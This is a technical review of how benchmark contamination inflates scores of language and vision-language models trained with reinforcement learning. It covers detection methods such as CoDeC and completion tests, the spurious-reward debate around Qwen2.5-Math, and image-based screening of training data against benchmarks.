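*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, which tests a whole benchmark for contamination instead of individual questions. The test is based on how a model responds to examples. Seeing one question from a benchmark that is new to the model usually makes the next one easier to predict. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra question adds little information and can disrupt the memorised pattern.

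The program calculates the average log-probability of the tokens in a question, first alone and then with another question from the same benchmark in front of it. The difference Δ is negative if the extra question made the text less predictable. The CoDeC score is the share of the *N* questions for which this happens:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0].$$

For example, if Δ is negative for 425 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model was not trained on score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

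On models with public training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999. This result can't be compared with Self-Critique's 0.70, because CoDeC classifies whole datasets, which is much easier than classifying single questions. CoDeC needs about 100 questions for a stable score, more than three times as many as in a year's AIME.

A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test questions leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the score also became high for MMLU questions outside the training data. CoDeC thus measures how far a model has adapted to a type of question, so training on legitimate variants could also raise the score.

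The detector may also miss leaks in RLVR data. Its score depends on the probability the model assigns to the question's text, which reinforcement learning does not train directly. Zawalski and colleagues' controlled tests used pretraining and fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that further reinforcement learning can weaken the signals that most detectors use. A low detector score is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

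## Leaks in the base model and the gains credited to reinforcement learning

A developer can remove every leaked question from the reinforcement-learning data and still report an inflated score, because the base model's pretraining data may have included the test questions. Pretraining data includes web pages and code repositories, some of which contain benchmark questions with full solutions. If the base model has memorized a solution, reinforcement learning can make the model more likely to output it, even when the training queries don't include the question.

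Benchmark leaks in the base model also distort research on reinforcement learning. Researchers usually judge a training method by how much it raises a benchmark score, and a weak method can look effective if the model has already memorised part of the benchmark.

### A planted leak

Kocyigit deliberately added benchmark test questions to pretraining data and tracked their effect through later training. The study continued pretraining four small base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the contaminated version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions, while the clean version's data had none. Each model then went through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data.

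The contaminated 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model pulled ahead of the clean version on GSM8K after training on the test questions, but their scores were level by the end of pretraining. Comparing the scores at that point would not have revealed the leak. Further training on clean data reopened the gap. The contaminated models led by more than 2 points in almost every comparison, and the largest lead was about 4 points.

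After fine-tuning, the contaminated models gained an extra lead only on GSM8K, but after reinforcement learning they also led by a smaller margin on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions. The leads on the two tests were closer together in the larger models. Kocyigit concludes that reinforcement learning turned part of the leaked material into a more general skill. GSMPlus is weak support for this because its questions are variants of the leaked ones. HumanEval showed the same pattern and is better evidence because its Python tasks do not derive from MBPP.

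The gaps are close to the smallest that GSM8K can reliably detect. If two models each solve about half of the 1,319 questions, the study's formula gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the difference between their scores, and that excludes variation between training runs. No single gap of 2 to 4 points is conclusive, but the agreement across two model families and two benchmarks makes chance a less likely explanation.

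### Completing a question from its opening

Outside researchers rarely have an uncontaminated version of a released model to compare it with. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models could complete benchmark questions from their opening words.

1. The program cuts each question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text.
2. The model continues the text, always choosing its most probable next token.
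3. The program checks whether the continuation matches the rest of the question exactly, and whether it contains the correct answer.

One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, given only those words, completed the question, which asks how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

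The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly when it saw the first 80%, 60% and 40% of the text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8%, 54.6%, 39.2% | 17.8%, 3.8%, 0.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4%, 42.2%, 36.1% | 4.8%, 0%, 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7%, 20.0%, 16.7% | 13.3%, 0%, 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7%, 0%, 0% | 10.0%, 0%, 0% |
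| MinervaMath | 272 | 2.9%, 0.4%, 0% | 2.2%, 0%, 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 5.0%, 0%, 0% | 5.0%, 0%, 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the last 40% of more than half the MATH-500 problems, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them. The results with 80% of the text are weaker evidence of this. Both models came out before AIME 2025, yet they completed five and three of its questions, presumably because contest problems often end in stock phrases.

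The AIME results are based on very few questions. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 (20%) and none of the 30 from 2025. If both exams were equally easy to complete, all six completions would fall in the same year about once in 42 times. That is fairly good evidence of a difference, but the true rate for 2024 could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

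### Answers to questions the model has not fully read

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given the full text, 53.6% when given 60% of it and 41.2% when given 40%. On AIME 2024, it answered four problems correctly whether given the full text or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly when given the full text and none when given 60% or less.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B is less informative because the model answered only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the full text and 2.4% from 60% of it, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with the full text to 15.0% with 60% of it. It kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

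In the extended version of the paper, Wu and colleagues ran the same test on the newer Qwen3 models. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the problems in MATH-500 and 23.3% in AIME 2024, but none in AIME 2025. The post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8% in MATH-500 and none in AIME 2024. The post-trained model may have learned to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, so a low completion rate in such a model is poor evidence that its training data excluded the test.

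These results affect how to interpret Huang and colleagues' comparison of training with and without leaked questions. The larger of their two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base, could already reproduce nearly a third of MATH-500. Training on the leaked questions may therefore have added little, and removing them from the reinforcement-learning data could not have made the MATH-500 score free of contamination.

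### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve greatly even when the rewards had nothing to do with the correct answers. They trained it for 300 steps on questions from DeepScaleR and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the reference answer | 29.1 points |
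| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | it matches a wrong answer that won such a vote | 24.1 points |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it has a final result in a box | 13.8 points |

On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and Olmo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

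Random rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, so whatever Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed to score about 71% on MATH-500 after training with them must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues suggest that it was a set of useful reasoning habits, while Wu and colleagues argue that it was mainly remembered test questions.

### How a coin toss can change a model

Both groups explain the effect through a feature of GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the other rewards for the same query and calculates an advantage:

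$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If four of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, the first four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the rewarded answers more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. When rewards are assigned at random, the advantages average out to zero over many draws, so one might expect the model to change only in random directions.

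However, GRPO also limits how far each update can go, which is called clipping. With the usual setting, it stops raising a token's probability once that probability is more than 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it below 0.8 times the old value. A token that started at 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.6 and 0.4, but a token that started at 0.85 can reach only the lower one, because the upper one would be 1.02. Below the lower limit, the algorithm ignores changes that would reduce the probability further but still applies changes that would raise it. On average, random rewards therefore make very probable tokens slightly more probable.

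The model therefore comes to favour what it was already likely to write. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, Wu and colleagues found that the numbers in Qwen's final answers already had high probabilities before training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, typical probabilities were closer to 0.5, where both limits apply and the bias largely disappears.

### The part of the gain due to the chat template

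A simpler cause of much of the improvement may be the chat template, the set of markers and instructions that presents a question as a message from a user. Base models are usually trained on plain text, so the template can make them perform worse. Wu and colleagues measured its effect on MATH-500 scores before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
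| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% |

Shao and colleagues measured their gains from a baseline of 49.4%, which is close to the model's score with the template. Training with random rewards raised the score to about 70.8%, still below the untrained model's score without the template. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%. On these figures, removing the template would have produced nearly 23 of the 29 points gained from correct rewards, and training added about six more. This split is rough because the two groups' test conditions were not identical.

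Shao and colleagues found that the model was unusually sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including Shao's, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

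The same problem probably affects the majority-vote results of Zuo and colleagues. With a starting score of 72.2%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 would be 11.2 points instead of 36.7.

A model can recover from an unsuitable template without a leak, so this part of the gain is not in itself evidence of contamination. But the template also suppresses recall. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the MATH-500 problems with the template and 53.6% without it. Training that overcomes the template could therefore restore both ordinary problem-solving and the ability to recall answers.

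### The case for reasoning habits

Shao and colleagues most closely examined code reasoning, in which a model writes a Python program as part of its answer and predicts the program's output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It was right in 60.9% of those and in 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

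To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B, which uses code badly, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Averaged across the rewards, 58% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from training came from questions on which it switched from plain language to code.

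Python use does not explain all of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward no longer raised the MATH-500 score, but the incorrect reward raised it as much as before. They suggest that other changes, such as less repetition, also helped.

The evidence also doesn't cleanly separate a habit of writing code from a leak of benchmark problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped writing code when the researchers retold benchmark problems with a different story. Wu and colleagues found Python in some of Qwen's answers to incomplete test questions. If the pretraining data contained benchmark problems with Python solutions, the familiar wording could trigger both the code and the remembered solution.

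### The case for remembered answers

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if Qwen's mathematical ability explained the gains, random rewards should also work on problems the model could not have seen. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions with one to 20 operations from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five operations and tested it on 300 others, then did the same for expressions with ten operations.

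The answers are often long decimals, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers instead gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and the true value *b*, the reward is

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},1\right).$$

If the true value is 8 and the model answers 8.4, the absolute error is 0.4 and the relative error is 0.05, so the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.775.

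| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Large gain | Steady gain |
| Random | Clear gain | Unstable, with at most a small gain |
| Wrong majority answer | Clear gain | Unstable, with at most a small gain |
| Inverted (high for wrong answers, low for right ones) | Not run | Rapid collapse |

After training with correct rewards, the model's average reward on the arithmetic problems was higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small gains on five-step problems, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. On MATH-500, random rewards brought the model to roughly the level it had without the template.

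They also measured the overlap between each model's answers before and after training, using the longest common subsequence. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They interpret the stability on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. The answers could also be stable because standard contest problems have standard solutions, which leave less room for variation.

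Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the arithmetic results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 because it tests the accuracy of long calculations, in which a model gains little from writing a program that it cannot run. A habit that helps with word problems could fail on such expressions even if MATH-500 had never leaked. New word problems of similar difficulty would be a fairer control.

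### Results from other models

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. By their calculation, the main part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, but they too saw large differences between runs.

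Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. If rewards are based on correctness, the rewards for the 12 correct answers exceed the group's average by a total of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. If coin tosses set the rewards, the expected total is zero, a loss of 3. If 15 of the 16 answers are correct, the loss is only about 0.9. This may explain why training is more stable for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve, because random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however many there are.

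Their main evidence against contamination is a Llama model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, in a run without clipping that later became unstable. But the researchers report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1, so this result doesn't rule out contamination. The starting score also looks too low, since Zuo and colleagues measured 89.6% for what appears to be the same model before training. The gain from random rewards may therefore again have come from correcting a problem with the test conditions.

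The more persuasive evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not achieve similar gains in the same experiment. Shao and colleagues did see the smaller model improve, though more slowly, so the two groups' results conflict. If Chen and colleagues are right, a leak in the base model is not enough for random rewards to work.

### New word problems for Olmo 2

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that random rewards can work without leaked questions. The study used newly generated GSM8K-style problems and models saved at different points in Olmo 2's training.

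After ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the new problems. Training with correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. The researchers then used a version midtrained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, task-focused data. It started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

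The effect was less reliable than the average suggests. Across twelve versions from midtraining, the mean change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Reporting only the best run would make the method look much more effective than it was.

Leaked test questions cannot explain these gains, because the test questions were new. Midtraining may still have included many similar problems, so the result doesn't show that the model acquired a wider skill. Mao and colleagues' experiment also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' account. When the two versions were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, the midtrained one improved more. With answers written by the midtrained version, the mean gains were 13.7 points for that version and 2.9 points for the earlier one. Both versions had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers,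 so something else about the starting model must matter.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. A midtrained version that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. A model can therefore greatly improve its score on a maths test without training on any real questions. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way to produce answers.

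These findings are consistent with several causes of Qwen's gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) still favours memory as the explanation and proposes that random and incorrect rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is strong, but how much of the gain came from recall is unknown. Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026 to state that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

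### Comparing old tests with new ones

The most direct check is to compare scores on an old test and a newly written one. Wu and colleagues report these scores for models before any further training. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts at each question, without the chat template.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.3% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
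| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.4% | 0.4% | 3.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell by 11.4 points from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, but we can't attribute the whole drop to a leak. Llama's score also fell, by 5 points, although its base model could not complete any AIME 2024 problem from 60% of the text. The 2025 exam may have been harder for these models. If that lowered Qwen's score by the same 5 points, a leak could explain the remaining drop of a little over 6 points, or about two of the 30 questions.

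Averaging over many attempts is essential with so few questions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each question once, choosing the most probable token at each step, it solved four AIME 2024 problems and five AIME 2025 problems. From that run alone, the AIME 2024 score would not have looked inflated.

The new tests also show that a contaminated model can still have real mathematical ability. All three Qwen models beat Llama on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, where none of the models could complete a question from 60% of its text. A high completion rate on an old benchmark is a reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model cannot do mathematics.

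Altered questions, unlike new ones, can show whether a model has stored only the answers to a benchmark, because such a model should fail when the numbers change. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave correct answers when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions. It had evidently learned more than the answers, perhaps including solution methods tied to familiar wording. Changing the numbers would not expose that kind of leak, since the methods would still work. GSMPlus may have the same weakness, because the contaminated models in Kocyigit's study led on it after reinforcement learning.

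## Questions with images: screening and distorted scores

Some questions about images have almost no text. In many geometry problems, the diagram supplies all the lengths and angles, and the text is only "Find x." Neither text rules nor a judge that reads only text can tell two such problems apart. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for example, the overlap scores, the embeddings and the judge all work on the text of the prompt. Developers who use RLVR to train vision-language models, which take images and text as input, therefore have to compare the images too.

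### The same words or the same diagram

Suppose a benchmark has the question "Find *x*" with a diagram of a right triangle. The two shorter sides are labelled 6 and 8 and the longest is labelled *x*, so the answer is 10. The table shows how four simple rules would treat five invented training queries. The text rule removes a query with the same words as the test question, and the image rule removes a query with the same diagram. The rules in the last two columns combine these two.

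| Training query | Diagram | Answer | Leak? | Text rule | Image rule | Either matches | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find x." | The same triangle | 10 | Yes | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| "Find x." | Two parallel lines cut by a third, with equal angles of 3*x*° and 120° | 40 | No | Removed | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| "How long is the side marked x?" | The same triangle | 10 | Yes | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept |
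| "What is the area of the triangle?" | The same triangle | 24 | No | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| "What is the area of the circle?" | A circle of radius 3 | 9π | No | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

None of the rules classifies all five queries correctly. The text rule removes the harmless question about parallel lines and misses the reworded question about the triangle. The image rule catches both leaks but also removes the harmless question about the triangle's area. Removing a query if either part matches wrongly removes both harmless questions. Requiring both parts to match misses one leak.

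The usual n-gram rules do even worse here. They look for a run of eight matching words, and "Find x" has only two, so they would miss even an exact copy. MinHash on single words would give "Find x" a similarity of 1 to every other "Find x" problem, but only 1/8 to "How long is the side marked x?"

In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the DatologyAI team removed a training sample only if both its image and its text matched, because a match on one alone can mislead. The similarity thresholds were 0.95 for images and 0.8 for text. A similarity threshold tolerates some rewording, so this rule should miss fewer leaks than the strict version in the table. A language-model judge then checked a sample of the flagged pairs, which gives an estimate of the rule's precision but not its recall. The team applied the procedure to pretraining data, not to reinforcement-learning queries.

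### Four ways to compare images

Developers can compare images with four tools, which range from nearly free to expensive.

1. *File hash.* The program hashes the image file, as the ATLAS procedure does with text, so only identical files match. Even routine processing is enough to prevent a match. Many dataset builders shrink large images and convert them all to one colour format, which gives an unchanged picture a new hash.
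2. *Perceptual hash.* The program shrinks the image to a small grey square, for example 32 by 32 pixels. A mathematical transform then describes the square as a sum of light and dark patterns, from broad to fine. The program keeps the 64 broadest patterns and records a 1 for each one that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. Two images match if their 64-bit codes differ in only a few places.
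3. *Image embedding.* The program compares embeddings by cosine similarity, as with text, but a neural network for images produces them. A common choice is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network trained to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. Other networks represent what a picture shows, so they also give similar embeddings to two different photographs of a dog.
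4. *Vision-language judge.* A vision-language model sees both images with their questions and decides whether the training query gives away the test question. This is the only one of the four that takes the question into account, so it could remove the reworded triangle question and keep the one about area. Like a text judge, it is too expensive to run on every pair and depends on a cheaper search for candidates.

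The next table gives the likely effect of four edits, inferred from how the tools work. Error rates for mathematical diagrams would be more useful, but the papers on multimodal reinforcement learning discussed below report none.

| Tool | Cropped | Recoloured | Redrawn | One number in the diagram changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Perceptual hash | Often no match, because everything shifts within the frame | Match, unless light and dark are swapped | Usually no match | Match |
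| Copy-detection embedding | Match, if most of the picture remains | Match | Often no match | Match |
| Vision-language judge | Recognised, unless the crop removes a label | Recognised | Usually recognised | Told apart, if the judge reads the number correctly |

Small changes to an image matter most in mathematics. Suppose a question shows a right triangle with legs labeled 6 and 8 and asks for the hypotenuse, x. Changing the 6 to 15 changes the answer from 10 to 17 but alters only a few pixels, so a perceptual hash or an embedding would treat the two diagrams as copies. This is the visual equivalent of a changed-number variant. Comparing the text would not help, because the text of both questions is "Find x."

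Redrawing a figure causes the opposite error, a missed duplicate. Two textbooks may print the same problem with triangles of different proportions, because neither drawing has to be to scale. An embedding that represents the content of the images might match them, but it would probably also match many unrelated triangles.

### Choosing a threshold for images

Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, compared a training collection of 24 million samples with the test images of 66 benchmarks. They used SSCD with a threshold of 0.95, chosen to limit false positives. They studied the effect of removing the flagged images but left them in the published dataset, because a matching image does not prove that a sample is contaminated. The example of the triangle's area supports this reasoning. However, anyone who reuses the dataset now has to do the screening, which the team made easier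 by publishing its code and the embeddings of the benchmark images.

A lower threshold can still be selective. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents a Vietnamese model for matching images with captions, used SSCD with a threshold of 0.8 and flagged 401 of the 558 test images in one captioning benchmark (72%) but none of the 3,600 in another. However, a threshold that works for photographs may not suit diagrams, because photographs differ from one another far more than diagrams of triangles do.

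ViCLIP-OT had little training data, so its developers removed the flagged images from the tests rather than from the training set. This left only 157 images in the first benchmark, and scores on those can't be compared with other models' scores on the full set.

Counting matching images can greatly exaggerate how many questions have leaked. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared three general image benchmarks with three large collections of captioned images. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, as many as 84.46% of a benchmark's images also appeared in a training collection. When GPT-4 checked whether the question and answer had leaked as well, the highest rate was 33.13%. The two maximums may come from different combinations of benchmark and collection, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the exaggeration.

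A threshold can also come from data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) starts from the distances between images in a reference set that stands for chance resemblance. It sets the threshold τ at a low quantile of those distances:

$$\tau = Q_{\alpha},\qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

Only 1% of the reference distances are shorter than τ, so a benchmark image closer than τ to a training image is unusual. The paper found that the medical benchmark SLAKE-En had 10 to 100 times as many flagged images as a comparable clean benchmark. SLAKE-En also stayed well above a second control as α varied from 0.001 to 0.1.

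The reference distances came from natural images, which look less alike than medical scans do. The threshold might therefore flag unrelated scans, although the low rate on the comparable benchmark suggests this was not the main cause. The paper treats a flag only as a sign that a test image is unusually close to a published figure. Developers of mathematics data could use the same approach with distances between geometry diagrams that they know are different.

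### What multimodal reinforcement-learning papers disclose

Practice varies widely across five papers on vision-language models trained with RLVR: *Stable-MM-R1* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *MM-Eureka* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2025), *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Reinforcement-learning queries | Comparison with benchmarks |
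|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | About 189,000 | MinHash on the text and a perceptual hash on the images |
| Wang and colleagues | About 2,000 | Exact match of question and image, for seven benchmarks |
| Meng and colleagues | 15,616, plus about 2,000 for the larger model | Only with their own test set |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 74,000 | None described |
| Lin and colleagues | 40,000 | None described |

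Ye and colleagues removed queries whose text had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 to any test question, and used a perceptual hash to filter out duplicate images. They acknowledge that these checks can't rule out leaks that match only in meaning, and they don't report how many queries the checks removed. If a match on either the text or the image was enough for removal, the filter would make both false removals in the triangle example. This may have happened often, because one of their sources is Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems, many with only a few words of text.

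It is also unclear what the 189,000 queries consist of. The three named sources are Geometry3K, part of the MM-Eureka data and ViRL39K. Their published sizes add up to fewer than 60,000 questions, so the total probably includes other material or several versions of each question.

Wang and colleagues checked every stage of training, including 1.37 million fine-tuning examples, and found no exact overlap of question and image with any of their seven benchmarks. This is the strictest form of the "both match" rule. It would miss the reworded triangle question and perhaps a copy with a resized image, depending on how they compared the images.

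Their reinforcement-learning set has only 2,000 queries, so the model would practice any leaked question many times. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, with 32 queries per step and 16 answers per query. That is up to 24 passes over the data and 384 graded attempts at each query, compared with about 30 attempts in the text-only runs by Huang and colleagues. The small size also makes manual review a realistic alternative to exact matching, because a person could compare each query with its closest test question in a few days.

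Meng and colleagues verified that their training questions did not overlap with their own test set, but they describe no such check for the five public benchmarks they also report scores on. They collected their questions from Chinese textbooks and exam papers and had a language model help translate them into English. If a benchmark includes another translation of the same exam question, the two versions will share a diagram but not their wording, and a rule that compares only text will miss the leak.

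Zhang and colleagues calculated image and text similarity only to remove duplicates among their own training queries, though they could have used the same method to compare the queries with the benchmarks. Lin and colleagues used an n-gram rule to remove repetitive written solutions and a language model to check the solutions' final answers. Unlike the two-stage screening described earlier, neither step involved a benchmark.

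None of the five papers describes pairing text matching with an LLM judge to find leaked test questions. The closest example is the pretraining procedure in *20/20 Vision Language Models*.

Three of the five teams also used ViRL39K. Lin and colleagues praise it as cleaned, reformatted and verified, but that describes the quality of its questions and answers, not their overlap with benchmarks. If ViRL39K contains leaked questions, all three teams' datasets could contain them too, and only Ye and colleagues describe a check that might have caught them.

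### Benchmarks and training sets with the same sources

MathVista takes most of its questions from existing datasets, including Geometry3K and three sets of school science questions (AI2D, ScienceQA and TQA). MathVerse also draws on older geometry datasets. The same datasets appear in reinforcement-learning data. Ye and colleagues used Geometry3K, Zhang and colleagues used TQA, and Lin and colleagues used all four.

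A shared source does not prove that test questions leaked, since these datasets have separate training and test portions. But dataset builders can lose track of which questions belong to which portion when they merge and rewrite data. Wiedmann and colleagues merged three versions of AI2D circulating online. The version of Geometry3K that Lin and colleagues took from *FineVision* has 9,716 samples, more than three times as many as the original, so it must include rewritten or additional questions. Excluding the original test portion would require matching the diagrams.

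An experiment by Meng and colleagues gives some idea of how training on a shared source can affect a score. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model in two stages, first on their own school mathematics questions and then on about 2,000 questions from Geometry3K.

| Stage | MathVista | MathVista, geometry only | MathVerse | MathVision | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 74.0% | 49.9% | 40.1% | 69.1% |
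| After school mathematics | 72.0% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 33.6% | 73.5% |
| After Geometry3K | 74.8% | 70.2% | 56.5% | 34.4% | 73.4% |

The second stage raised the score on MathVista's geometry section by 13.5 points. The section has 208 of the 1,000 questions in the version of MathVista that most papers use, so the gain is 28 questions, or 2.8 points on the whole test. MathVista's overall score rose by the same amount, so the geometry section accounts for the entire net improvement. The other three benchmarks changed by less than a point.

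Either a leak or practice on questions in the style of Geometry3K could produce this pattern. The size of the second training set matches Geometry3K's training portion, which would be a legitimate source unless MathVista took questions from it. The model had also scored 74.0% on the geometry section before any reinforcement learning, so the second stage may have restored an ability that the first stage had damaged. If Geometry3K had leaked into both benchmarks, the MathVerse score should have risen as well.

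MathVista labels each question with its source, so anyone with the model could compare its gains on the Geometry3K questions with its gains on the other geometry questions. A much larger gain on the Geometry3K questions would suggest that the shared source contributed to it. Meng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

WeMath, a benchmark of school mathematics with images, is a similar case. Its creators later released a training dataset, We-Math 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues used, as did Wang and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run, the WeMath score rose by 11.8 points, from 67.2% to 79.0%. No other image benchmark gained more than 7.0 points.

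When Wang and colleagues extended a comparison run from 2,000 to 5,000 steps, the WeMath score rose from 77.8% to 82.3%, while scores on the other six benchmarks fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points. They suggest that the model had overfitted to its reinforcement-learning data. This resembles the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues describe, in which a model improves at one benchmark but not at the wider skill. However, this was a single run, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,000 queries came from We-Math 2.0.

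By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model of Lin and colleagues improved less on two benchmarks that were also training sources than on two other tests. From the starting model to the end of reinforcement learning, it gained 2.2 points on AI2D and 2.1 on ScienceQA, the benchmarks used as sources, compared with 13.2 on MathVision and 13.6 on a chart-reasoning test. The starting scores on AI2D and ScienceQA were already 85.7% and 95.4%, which left less room for improvement. The reinforcement-learning set was also a random sample of a much larger collection, so it probably had only about 240 questions from AI2D and 130 from ScienceQA.

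### Questions that never needed the image

A model can answer some image questions correctly without seeing the image. It may have memorised the answer, or the question's text or general knowledge may be enough. For example, anyone who has heard of Saturn can answer a question that asks which planet in the picture is known for its rings. Only memorised answers are evidence of a leak. The other cases are faults in the benchmark, which removing training data would not fix.

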